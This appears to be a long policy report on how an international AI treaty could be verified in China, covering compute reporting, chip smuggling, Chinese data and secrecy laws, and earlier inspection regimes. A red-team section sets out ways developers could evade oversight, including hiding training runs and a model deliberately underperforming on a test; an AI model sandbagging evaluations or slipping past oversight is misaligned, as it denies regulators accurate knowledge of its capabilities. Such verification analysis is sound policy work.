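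Beijing's decision to carry out the assessment suggests that it had not learned enough from routine reports. It also shows that the central government can ask every province for this information when it has a reason to. The answers may be inflated, because city officials who had won subsidies for a computing hub would want it to look large and busy. A treaty that capped computing power would reverse the incentive, and the same officials might leave things out.

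Idle data centres would be a particular problem for inspectors. Their owners need customers, so they may not ask many questions. A developer could rent capacity in several half-empty buildings in different provinces, and no single local office would see the whole training run. Linking distant sites slows training, so splitting the work this way would be easier for some tasks, such as generating training data or letting copies of a model practise, than for others.

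Smuggled chips are even harder to count. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and middlemen have smuggled many in through other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers falsify paperwork and the chips pass through several owners.

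Beijing might know more than Washington about smuggled Nvidia chips in China. Chinese companies that bought them had broken American rules, but until recently they had little reason to hide the chips from their own government. That began to change in 2025. In November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and had told projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones. An operator that wanted to keep its Nvidia chips would now have a reason to leave them out of its reports to Beijing. If Beijing then copied those reports into a treaty declaration, the declaration would be false even though the central government had acted in good faith.

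### The challenge to *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* is a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI. Its first phase would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators, with some independence from politicians, would enforce the rules and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies.

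A red-team essay on the proposal, meaning one that deliberately looks for ways it could fail, argues that this design would not survive contact with China's political system. The essay describes three ways in which developers could escape the rules while the central government still supported the treaty:

- Regulators come under pressure from politicians and industry. They overlook one under-reported training run, then a test in which a model has deliberately performed badly, and eventually lose track of what a leading developer is doing.
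- A developer becomes a "regional champion". Local officials help it to shape its safety assessments, delay inspections and filter what Beijing hears.
- A developer trains several smaller models on local and grey-market chips, each below the licensing threshold, and then merges them into a much more capable one. Regulators who rely on the company's paperwork do not notice.

The second scenario has the best evidence, since it closely resembles what happened with air pollution. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than polluting factories, though, so a central team could visit all of them. But a hidden training run is harder to detect than smog, which anyone with a monitor can measure.

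The evidence for the first scenario is weaker. One of the essay's examples, Ant's cancelled share sale, shows that Chinese regulators act on political priorities. But in that case political pressure led to tighter control of a powerful company. Regulators who follow the leadership could enforce a treaty strictly for as long as the leadership wanted them to.

The third scenario is the least convincing as described. Merging separately trained models usually produces a far weaker model than one large run using the same total computation. A developer would do better to split a single run into stages, at different sites or under different company names, and report each stage as a separate small project. A treaty could counter this by counting all the computation that went into a model and its predecessors, but inspectors would then need reliable records of which earlier models each one was built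 from. The essay also suggests that evasion is especially likely in China because companies there face fierce competition and weak liability. Its main recent example is Pinduoduo's app, and a single retailer is weak evidence of how Chinese AI developers compare with American ones.

No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has hidden a training run from Beijing. This is not very reassuring, because no Chinese rule has yet required developers to declare training runs, so they have had no such requirement to evade.

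The essay's remedies include central supervision that bypasses local governments, technical competence in place of formal independence, and perhaps a role for the Party committees inside companies. It cites research linking Party members' involvement to greater transparency in food safety regulation, but leaves open whether this would carry over to AI. The experience in Hebei most strongly supports central supervision. Central inspectors and automatic monitors both worked there because they gave Beijing information that local officials could not edit. They also worked because Beijing wanted accurate figures, which may not be true in the essay's final scenario, where China's leaders no longer want to keep the treaty.

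## What does Chinese law forbid companies to show foreigners?

Chinese companies could not simply show foreign inspectors their records of training runs, even if Beijing had accurate records of every run in the country. Two laws forbid companies to give data to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Others restrict the sharing of state secrets and material related to national security, and the export of important data. Officials can decide after the fact what terms in several of these laws mean, so an employee might not know whether it was legal to show an inspector a file.

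### Data for foreign courts and police

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is a blocking provision that forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in mainland China to the "justice or law enforcement institutions of foreign countries" (DigiChina's translation) unless the competent Chinese authorities approve. The ban also applies to multinational companies that operate in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). It covers all data, so companies would need approval to give these institutions a chip count, a training log or a set of model weights.

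The law doesn't name the competent authorities or explain how to apply for their approval. In 2021 Jones Day expected the government to issue more detailed rules. In April 2026 testimony, Cory still cited the firm's analysis that the law leaves unclear how to get approval and what counts as a transfer. So it is unclear whether an engineer "provides" a log by letting an inspector read it on a screen.

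Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets a similar rule for personal information. Translations differ on who must obey it. The official English version, which Du and Yu reproduce, forbids any organisation or individual to provide the data. A translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, matches the Chinese text more closely and applies the ban to "personal information processors". A processor is whoever decides why and how to use the information, which would normally be the company and not an engineer who works for it.

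Other jurisdictions also have blocking provisions. The European Union's data protection law, for example, generally recognises a foreign court's order to transfer personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement. China's version is unusually broad because Article 36 applies to every kind of data.

### Would a treaty inspectorate count as law enforcement?

Neither Chinese law defines what counts as a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. An international inspectorate could reasonably argue that it is not one, because it would not belong to any foreign country and would check whether a state was keeping a treaty rather than whether anyone had broken a law.

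A team of American officials would have a weaker argument, particularly if it included staff from the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls on chips. Even inspectors from another department might see serial numbers showing that a Chinese company had bought smuggled Nvidia chips. If they could pass those numbers to American prosecutors, Beijing would have good reason to treat the inspectors as law enforcement. A treaty could reduce this problem by forbidding inspectors to share their findings for any purpose other than verification.

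Both articles mention treaties, but neither exempts requests made under a treaty from the approval requirement. They require the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the relevant laws and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A separate sentence bans companies from answering without approval. A treaty could therefore oblige the Chinese government to approve a request, but a company that answered an inspector before the approval arrived would still be breaking the law. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law is a little more flexible, because it allows people to follow a treaty's conditions for sending personal information abroad.

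The wording makes it easier for China to submit a declaration than to let inspectors question companies directly. A developer that reports its training runs to a Chinese ministry gives nothing to a foreign body, and Article 36 leaves foreign requests to the Chinese authorities. The ministry could then pass on the figures unless a secrecy rule prevented it. But the article restricts access to the company's own computers, from which inspectors would probably learn more than from a ministry's summary.

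### State secrets and work secrets

The revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (National People's Congress, 2024) took effect on 1 May 2024. Besides military matters, Article 13 covers secrets about the economy, science and technology if a leak might harm national security or interests. The national secrecy administration can add other matters. According to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), the revision kept the original definition of a state secret.

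Rules from the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, in force since 1 May 2025, require officials to classify as little as possible and to base each decision on official catalogues. The catalogues list each kind of secret, its level, how long it stays secret and who may know it. But the law requires the government to publish them only "within the relevant scope" (Chinese text in NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024), so a private developer may be unable to check whether its work is listed.

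Article 17 lets central and provincial bodies classify information at all three levels of secrecy, and city-level bodies at the lower two. They can also authorise other organisations to classify. If it is unclear whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. In leak cases, investigators can ask the secrecy administration whether the material was secret. Under the State Council's 2024 implementing regulations, it normally has 30 days to answer, with a possible extension of 30 more. A person could therefore hand over an unmarked document and learn only during the investigation that officials considered it a state secret.

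Article 36 of the State Secrets Law covers data that become secret when combined, which could include chip counts. The number of chips in one commercial data centre is probably not a state secret. A list of every large data centre in China, with its location, chips and power supply, might be, since it would help a foreign military choose targets. A treaty declaration would be such a list. China's leaders already publish some national totals for computing capacity, so they could presumably release more, but the details that would be useful for verification also make the list sensitive.

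Training logs would most likely be secret if the run was for the armed forces or another classified customer. Weights could be secret for the same reason, or because officials had added the most advanced models to a catalogue. Such a listing would fit with the mid-2026 discussions about making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. If the developer has already published a model's weights, there would be no secret left to protect.

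Chinese officials can lawfully show foreigners state secrets. Article 44 of the implementing regulations requires the organisation that provides them to review the case, sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient and make sure the recipient keeps to it. A treaty inspectorate could use this route, but the agreement would have to let inspectors report what they saw to their governments.

The 2024 revision also brought "work secrets" into the law. Article 64 applies to information that state bodies, and organisations involved with state secrets, produce or obtain in their work. The information is not a state secret, but leaking it would do some harm. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* points out that the law does not define the category clearly. Under the regulations, each central state body sets the scope for its own sector.

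The rules on work secrets seem unlikely to cover most private companies' own records. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly concerns government agencies and related bodies, and that it was already in the Civil Servant Law of 2005. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* also finds that the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. But a chip count that is an ordinary business record at a company could become a work secret once it reached the industry ministry. A ministry's instructions to a company about how to receive foreign inspectors could also be a work secret.

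### The wider definition of espionage

Until July 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law's rule on passing information to foreigners covered only state secrets and intelligence. Article 4 of the revised law adds other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests". It is now espionage to steal, pry into, buy or illegally provide any of these for a foreign organisation, even one with no connection to a foreign intelligence service.

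Chinese officials describe AI as a matter of national security, so an unreleased model's weights could easily fall within this definition. Training logs and chip counts might too. In criminal cases, the secrecy administration decides whether material was a state secret or intelligence, but the law does not give it that role for the new category. State security officers would probably be the first to decide whether material belongs in it.

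The word "illegally" offers some protection, because an engineer who had proper approval to give an inspector a log would not be providing it illegally, whatever it contained. But the engineer would need to know which approvals were required and that someone had obtained them.

### Exporting important data

Important data must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it leaves the country. The assessment normally takes up to 45 working days after the agency accepts an application, but can take longer in complicated cases. The agency's guidance treats data as exported if people abroad can view it remotely, even if it stays on a Chinese server. If an inspectorate abroad monitored data centres over the internet, the data it received would therefore count as exported. Data that an inspector read inside the data centre might not count until the inspector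 took a copy or detailed notes home.

Article 21 of the Data Security Law requires regions and government departments to draw up catalogues of important data for their own areas and industries. According to Cory, the industry ministry's guidelines, in effect since April 2025, cover data on integrated circuits, key software and electronic components. He expects officials to increasingly apply the category to AI training and model data, but cites no rule that already classifies all such data as important.

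Rules from March 2024 were meant to make data exports easier. Companies must identify and declare important data, but they don't have to apply for an assessment of data unless an authority has told them, or publicly announced, that it is important. Cory cites a DigiChina analysis by Sacks, Chen Zeng and Webster, who found the two instructions seemingly contradictory and saw no sign that official guidance or practice had clarified them. A developer that had received no notice could reasonably argue that it was free to export its logs, but regulators could still decide otherwise later.

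A developer that had received no notice could reasonably argue that its logs were free to leave, but regulators could still decide otherwise later.

This table shows how each rule might apply to the evidence an inspectorate would want. Most entries are judgements, because no Chinese authority has ruled on these cases.

| Rule | Chip counts | Training logs | Unreleased weights | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
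| Data Security Law, Art. 36 | Covered | Covered | Covered | "Competent authorities", which the law does not name |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 41 | Not covered | Covered if they identify staff | Usually not covered | "Competent authorities", again unnamed |
| State Secrets Law | Possible for national lists and military sites | Possible for classified projects | Possible if a catalogue lists them | Bodies with classification powers; the secrecy administration if unclear |
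| Counter-Espionage Law | Possible | Possible | Likely | State security agencies at first |
| Important data rules | Possible for detailed lists | Possible | Likely for leading models | CAC, industry regulators and local authorities |

### The penalties compared

Under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, the maximum fine for giving data to foreign law enforcement without approval is ten times the maximum for refusing to give it to Chinese police or state security. The amounts below are in yuan.

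| Conduct | Maximum for the company | Maximum for responsible staff |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing data to Chinese police or state security | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Giving data to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval | 5 million, and loss of its business licence | 500,000 |
| Illegally exporting important data | 10 million, and loss of its business licence | 1 million |
| Breaking the Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million or 5% of annual turnover, and loss of its business licence | 1 million, and a temporary ban from senior posts |

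The 10 million yuan maximum for important data comes from the Chinese text of Article 46. DigiChina's translation leaves out the higher penalties for serious cases, apparently by mistake.

The tenfold difference applies only when an unapproved disclosure has serious consequences. Otherwise the maximum fine for disclosure is 1 million yuan, and officials may decide not to fine the company, whereas a company that refuses Chinese agencies must pay at least 50,000 yuan. Refusing those agencies can also lead to detention under other laws. Still, a manager unsure whether a foreign inspector had approval would have good reason to refuse the inspector, because none of these laws penalises a company for doing so.

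Individuals face far heavier penalties under the Criminal Law. Article 111 sets a prison term of five to ten years for illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation. The term can rise to life in especially serious cases and is less than five years in minor ones.

### How officials have enforced the rules

No fine under Article 36 of the Data Security Law appears to be public. The better-known cases relied on other laws, and none involved a treaty inspector.

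In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Beijing's statistics bureau later fined the company about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for conducting surveys for foreigners without approval. Mintz said in March 2025 that all five employees had been released. The published penalty was based on survey rules, not secrecy or espionage law. If officials applied those rules to treaty inspectors, a foreign team counting chips across the country might need the bureau's approval too.

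In May 2023 state television showed officers raiding offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connects clients with paid industry experts. The broadcast accused Capvision of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information, and reported that a researcher at a state-owned company had received six years in prison for passing on secrets and intelligence. Officials could therefore punish experts for answering foreigners' questions even before the wider definition of espionage took effect. Engineers who saw such broadcasts might be reluctant to talk freely to inspectors.

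In the Dior case of September 2025, police found that the fashion company's Shanghai subsidiary had sent customers' personal information to its French head office without using an approved export route, properly informing the customers and obtaining their separate consent, or encrypting the data. They announced a penalty but not its size. Cory presents the case as evidence that the CAC has become stricter, although the police, not the CAC, announced it. The case shows that officials will enforce export rules even when a company sends data to its own parent.

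### An engineer and a training log

Suppose China has joined an AI treaty without changing any of these laws. An American inspector visits a private data centre and asks an engineer for the log of one customer's training run. The log records when the run started and ended, how many chips it used and which employees launched it.

The first relevant rule is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which covers data stored in China, including the log. If the inspector counts as foreign law enforcement, the engineer needs approval to share the log from an authority that the law doesn't name. The ban applies to individuals, so an engineer who shares the log without approval could be personally breaking the law. CSET's translators note that the Chinese term for "within the country" does not include Hong Kong, so the article wouldn't cover a log kept there. But sending the log to Hong Kong might itself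 be an export.

The employees' names are personal information, so Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law may require the company to get approval as well. The company could avoid this by removing the names, but then the inspector wouldn't know whom to interview.

The engineer next has to consider whether the log is a state secret. It carries no secrecy marking, but the customer might be working for the military without having told the data centre. In unclear cases, the implementing regulations give a state body ten working days to report the matter and the secrecy administration another ten to decide, so the inspector could wait a month. The log is probably not a work secret, but the ministry's instructions for the visit might be, so the engineer may be unable to show the inspector why the request was refused.

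A log that is not secret could still count as data related to national security under the Counter-Espionage Law. The engineer would be safe if the disclosure was legal, which depends on the earlier questions. The customer may also regard the log as a trade secret, and since 2021 the Criminal Law has included a separate offence of illegally providing trade secrets to foreign organisations.

Finally, if the inspector wants to take a copy of the log out of China, the company must work out whether the log is important data. It has to apply for an assessment only if a regulator has said that the log is important data, and the copy then can't leave China until the CAC makes its decision.

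The engineer would need written permission covering all of these laws, from officials with the power to give it. Approval from one agency would not be enough. The CAC could clear the export but could not declassify a military customer's log. The secrecy administration could rule that the log was not secret, but that ruling would not count as approval to release it under Article 36.

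## What happened when foreign inspectors came to China under earlier agreements?

Chinese officials have given foreign inspectors access under several earlier agreements. American inspectors have read the files of accounting firms in China since 2022, including files on large state-owned companies. Chinese authorities had kept them out for more than a decade before that. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants since the late 1990s, and a few nuclear sites under an agreement from 1989. The mission that went to Wuhan in 2021 to study the origins of COVID-19 got much less access.

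The audit dispute most closely resembles what an AI treaty would face, because private firms held the evidence and Chinese rules stopped them from handing it over.

### Why American audit inspectors could not get in

A company that sells shares in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts every year. The firm keeps work papers, which record what it checked and what evidence it relied on. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to inspect the firms that do these audits, wherever they are based. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the work papers and question the staff to find out whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They do not redo the audit.

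Many Chinese companies listed in New York used accounting firms in China that belong to international networks such as KPMG and PwC. American law required these firms to cooperate with the PCAOB. But in 2009 China's stock market regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), issued rules that limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The rules kept work papers on the mainland and gave Chinese regulators the leading role in any on-site inspection.

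In 2013, the two governments agreed to exchange work papers when either was investigating a suspected violation, but WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information* noted that the deal did not allow inspections. This limit matters because inspectors, unlike investigators, examine files without already suspecting a violation. A pilot inspection programme began in 2016 but soon stalled because the PCAOB thought it was not getting enough access.

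The accounting firms faced conflicting demands from the Chinese and American governments. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest networks for withholding documents about clients it suspected of fraud. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply, and they accepted the risk of losing their American work rather than defy Beijing. An administrative judge ordered a six-month ban in January 2014, and a year later the firms settled for $500,000 each.

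In April 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which had listed on Nasdaq a year earlier, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required the PCAOB to determine each year whether a foreign government was preventing it from "completely" inspecting audit firms in that country. After three such findings in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that used those firms. The first ban could have come in 2024.

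The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It counted 15 accounting firms there that had signed audits for 191 public companies, with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion on all exchanges.

### The August 2022 protocol

Chinese officials began to make concessions the following spring. In March 2022 the PCAOB opened three investigations of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and in April the CSRC started helping it get the documents. The CSRC also proposed dropping the rule that Chinese regulators should lead inspections. On 26 August the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol.

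The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), published the day the agreement was signed, lists three main provisions. The PCAOB alone would choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities. Its staff would see complete work papers and could keep what they needed. They would also have direct access to everyone who had worked on the audits.

Neither side published the agreement, reportedly at China's request, and their public descriptions differed. The Chinese regulator said the two sides "will communicate and coordinate in advance" to plan inspections (CFO Brew, *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits*, 2022). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese account also differed in saying that the PCAOB would work from Hong Kong, that Chinese authorities would obtain and transfer all the materials and take part in interviews,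 and that the Data Security Law and other Chinese laws would govern access. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that the agreement was based on equivalence, so Chinese regulators could also inspect firms in the United States.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The PCAOB could choose which audits to inspect on its own and still need Chinese officials to bring the papers and the people to Hong Kong. But in the Chinese account, China controlled almost every step after that choice, and the Congressional Research Service warned that it could use this control to slow inspections or influence what inspectors saw.

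On 12 August, two weeks before the agreement was signed, five large and sensitive state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes and did not mention inspections, but leaving put their future audits out of the PCAOB's reach.

### How the PCAOB tested the agreement

The PCAOB would not accept the protocol as proof of access. Its next annual finding was due by the end of 2022, so it ran a trial. Its *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December describes the trial in detail.

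The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told the firms and the Chinese authorities only after signing the 2022 protocol. It deliberately picked the kinds of audit that Chinese authorities had refused to open to inspectors, including audits of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. The PCAOB started with five audits, three at one firm and two at the other. It then added two more, one at each firm, where the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. It chose an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork.

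The late additions are good evidence that the PCAOB made its own choices, and they gave the hosts less time to prepare. Firms can benefit greatly from knowing in advance which files inspectors will read. KPMG's American firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after its staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection lists and altered past audit work.

An inspection team of more than 30 staff, over twice the usual size, worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November 2022, about three weeks longer than usual. It read thousands of pages and asked to keep certain documents, which the Chinese authorities transferred in two batches, meeting both deadlines. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

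For the investigations, the PCAOB gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August. The CSRC arranged for them to appear, and the PCAOB finished taking testimony on 11 November, as planned. The PCAOB reported that it had received everything it requested, with no redactions. Its fact sheet does not mention whether Chinese officials sat in on the interviews, as the Chinese account had said they would. An auditor might speak less freely with an official in the room, even if nobody interfered.

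On 15 December 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had secured complete access for the first time and cancelled its 2021 findings. Its chair, Erica Williams, credited the threat of delisting. She also stressed that the decision concerned only access and was not, in the words of the PCAOB's statement that day, "a clean bill of health" for the firms.

The trial's fieldwork ended four months before the CSRC's replacement for the 2009 rules took effect on 31 March 2023, so officials had evidently approved access to the files under existing law. This suggests that Beijing could permit some inspections under an AI treaty quickly, without waiting for new legislation, although companies and their staff would be safer if the legislation were in place.

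### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published the first reports in May 2023. Its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits they read at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A deficiency was serious if PCAOB staff thought the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The rate across all firms the PCAOB inspected worldwide in 2022 was about 40%. But the PCAOB said it had expected high rates in China, and that the results resembled those from first inspections elsewhere.

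These results make it unlikely that the hosts had tidied up the files, since inspectors would then presumably have found fewer faults. Someone could still have removed a few sensitive pages, but hiding the gap would have been risky because work papers refer to one another and inspectors can question the staff who wrote them. Beijing also had little to lose from letting foreigners discover sloppy auditing, which embarrassed the accounting firms more than the state.

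The two firms accounted for 40% of the market value of US-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The PCAOB expected to have inspected firms covering 99% by the end of 2023. In December 2022, within days of the PCAOB's announcement, Congress voted to cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

The PCAOB also used its access to punish firms. In November 2023 it fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Most of the money came from two PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred the small Hong Kong firm Centurion ZD and its only partner over their audit work for Luckin and two other companies, Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported.

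In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm. He also mentioned a possible way around them. About 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, most of them with auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect an auditor in New York or Singapore without asking Beijing, but that auditor may still depend on people in China to do much of the checking. Botic said the PCAOB would look at these audits closely.

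American doubts grew in 2026. In February, Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would check for "robust access by competent auditors", working under American rules, to Chinese companies listed in the United States. Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) described the concern as a suspicion that China might be gaming the agreement. Atkins called the subject "one of the main issues" for the board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Neither report gives an example of China withholding a file.

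In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that he met the CSRC's chairman and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. He also watched his inspectors, who were no longer confined to Hong Kong, at work in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) ("PCAOB inspects audits in Shanghai as its chairman looks on") reported that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement took effect. The American side insisted it would not lower its standards in China. The PCAOB had still not reversed its 2022 finding.

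### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers much more of Chinese industry. China ratified it in April 1997, just before it came into force, and has since received hundreds of inspections from the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The sites include commercial plants that make or use chemicals with both civilian and military applications. The OPCW also inspects the destruction of chemical weapons that Japan's army abandoned in China in 1945, and China badly wants these weapons removed.

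China had legislation to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention before it joined. Regulations the State Council issued in December 1995 require companies to get a licence to make controlled chemicals and to report what they produce. The industry ministry now runs the system, compiles the companies' figures into China's declaration and accompanies the inspectors. A plant manager who admits OPCW inspectors is therefore following domestic rules, and does not have to decide whether foreigners may see the production records.

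The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors may do, in China as elsewhere. It sorts chemicals into schedules by the danger they pose. At a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspectorate must give at least 48 hours' notice and can normally stay up to 96 hours. At a plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, it must give at least 120 hours' notice and can normally stay up to 24 hours. The host state provides escorts, and it may object to particular inspectors in advance and protect confidential equipment and documents. Inspectors check whether the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of the most dangerous chemicals, sometimes by taking samples.

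These arrangements work for declared plants. For suspected cheating, the convention has a separate procedure called a challenge inspection, which lets one member demand an inspection of any place on another's territory. The member under suspicion has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, in China or anywhere else.

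The likely consequences seem to deter states from accusing one another. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful protector. China would not need a protector because it is powerful itself. If the US government demanded to search a Chinese military laboratory, it could expect China to retaliate, perhaps with a similar demand. It might also have to reveal how it had learned of the site, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

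The United States has instead published its suspicions. In recent annual compliance reports, the State Department has written that it cannot certify that China is meeting its obligations, citing Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could serve as weapons, such as powerful sedatives, some of it at military medical institutes. The OPCW has not found China in violation. Both positions can be right, because OPCW teams inspect declared industrial sites and the American concern is about laboratories they do not routinely visit.

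### Nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors see much less of China than of most countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are the accounting checks, cameras, seals and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty doesn't require safeguards in the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons, including China.

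China nevertheless volunteered to accept inspections under an agreement that took effect in 1989. China gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, from which it can later remove any facility, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The agency has inspected the Qinshan nuclear power station, a small research reactor near Beijing and a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that uses Russian centrifuges. State-owned companies or state institutions run all of these, so no private firm has faced conflicting demands from the agency and the Chinese government.

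Each year the IAEA concludes that the nuclear material under its safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. This conclusion does not cover China's weapons programme or the civilian plants the agency has not selected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities worldwide, and only a handful of those facilities are Chinese.

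China was the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in 2002. In countries without nuclear weapons, this kind of agreement gives the IAEA more information and lets its inspectors look for undeclared activity. China's version is far narrower and mostly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with those countries, which helps the agency detect secret programmes there.

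The Atomic Energy Law, in force since 15 January 2026, is China's first general statute on nuclear energy and gives the industry a firmer legal basis than the older administrative regulations did. It did not make the voluntary offer a duty, because the list of facilities still depends on China's agreement with the IAEA.

China has also stopped giving some information that it used to volunteer. In 1997, China and eight other countries agreed to publish their stocks of civilian plutonium every year. China's last figure, for the end of 2016, was about 41 kilograms. It stopped reporting while it was building fast reactors and plants to extract plutonium from used fuel, and the Pentagon has since warned that these could supply material for warheads. China broke no binding rule by stopping. If an AI agreement relied on voluntary reports, they could end in the same way, perhaps when they would be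 most useful.

### The mission to Wuhan

The World Health Organization (WHO) had no right to inspect anything in China. The International Health Regulations (2005), which bind almost every country, require governments to report serious outbreaks and share public health information about them, but do not let the WHO enter a laboratory or demand a hospital's files. So when the World Health Assembly asked the WHO in May 2020 to help find the source of the COVID-19 virus, the WHO had to negotiate terms with the Chinese government.

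The terms made the mission a joint study by 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. Chinese institutions did most of the work before the visitors arrived, and both halves of the team had to agree on the final report. In early January 2021 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, complained publicly that Chinese officials had not finished issuing permissions, although some members had already set out. The international experts spent four weeks in Wuhan from 14 January, two of them in quarantine.

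The foreign team visited hospitals, the Huanan seafood market, disease control centres and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where it spent a few hours. Almost all of these except the market were state institutions. The Chinese experts reported that they had searched about 76,000 patient records from October and November 2019 for early cases and found 92 people whose illness might have been COVID-19. None of the 67 whose blood they could later test had antibodies. The foreign team would have liked to examine how the Chinese experts had reduced 76,000 records to 92.

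The visiting experts also asked for the individual records of 174 people known to have fallen ill in December 2019, and received mostly summaries. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said that Chinese law barred the visitors from photographing or taking away some of the data, but that they had been able to look at it in Wuhan. The PCAOB, by contrast, had insisted on being able to keep documents. An expert who can only look at data on a screen during a meeting has little chance to test it or show it to a sceptical colleague.

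The joint WHO-China report of March 2021 judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" to be the origin of Covid-19. On the day it came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the possibility of a laboratory accident needed further investigation. Fourteen governments, including the United States, criticised the delays and the lack of complete data. That July, a Chinese vice-minister of health rejected the WHO's proposal for a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

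The WHO then set up a standing advisory group of scientists. In June 2025, the group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to natural spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. Despite repeated WHO requests, China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about research and safety at the city's laboratories. In a white paper two months before the report, the Chinese government said that it had shared everything it should and that the search ought to move to other countries.

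Missing data left the origin of COVID-19 in doubt, even though an animal source was well supported. If the virus did come from an animal, China's secrecy has led to years of mistaken suspicion about its laboratories.

### What separated the open cases from the closed ones

| | Audits | Chemical plants | Nuclear sites | Wuhan mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected organisations | Private accounting firms | State-owned and private plants | State-owned companies and institutions | Hospitals, laboratories, a market |
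| Legal duty | American law on the firms; a protocol between regulators | Treaty duty on China; Chinese regulations on companies | A voluntary offer by China | A duty to share health information, but not to accept inspectors |
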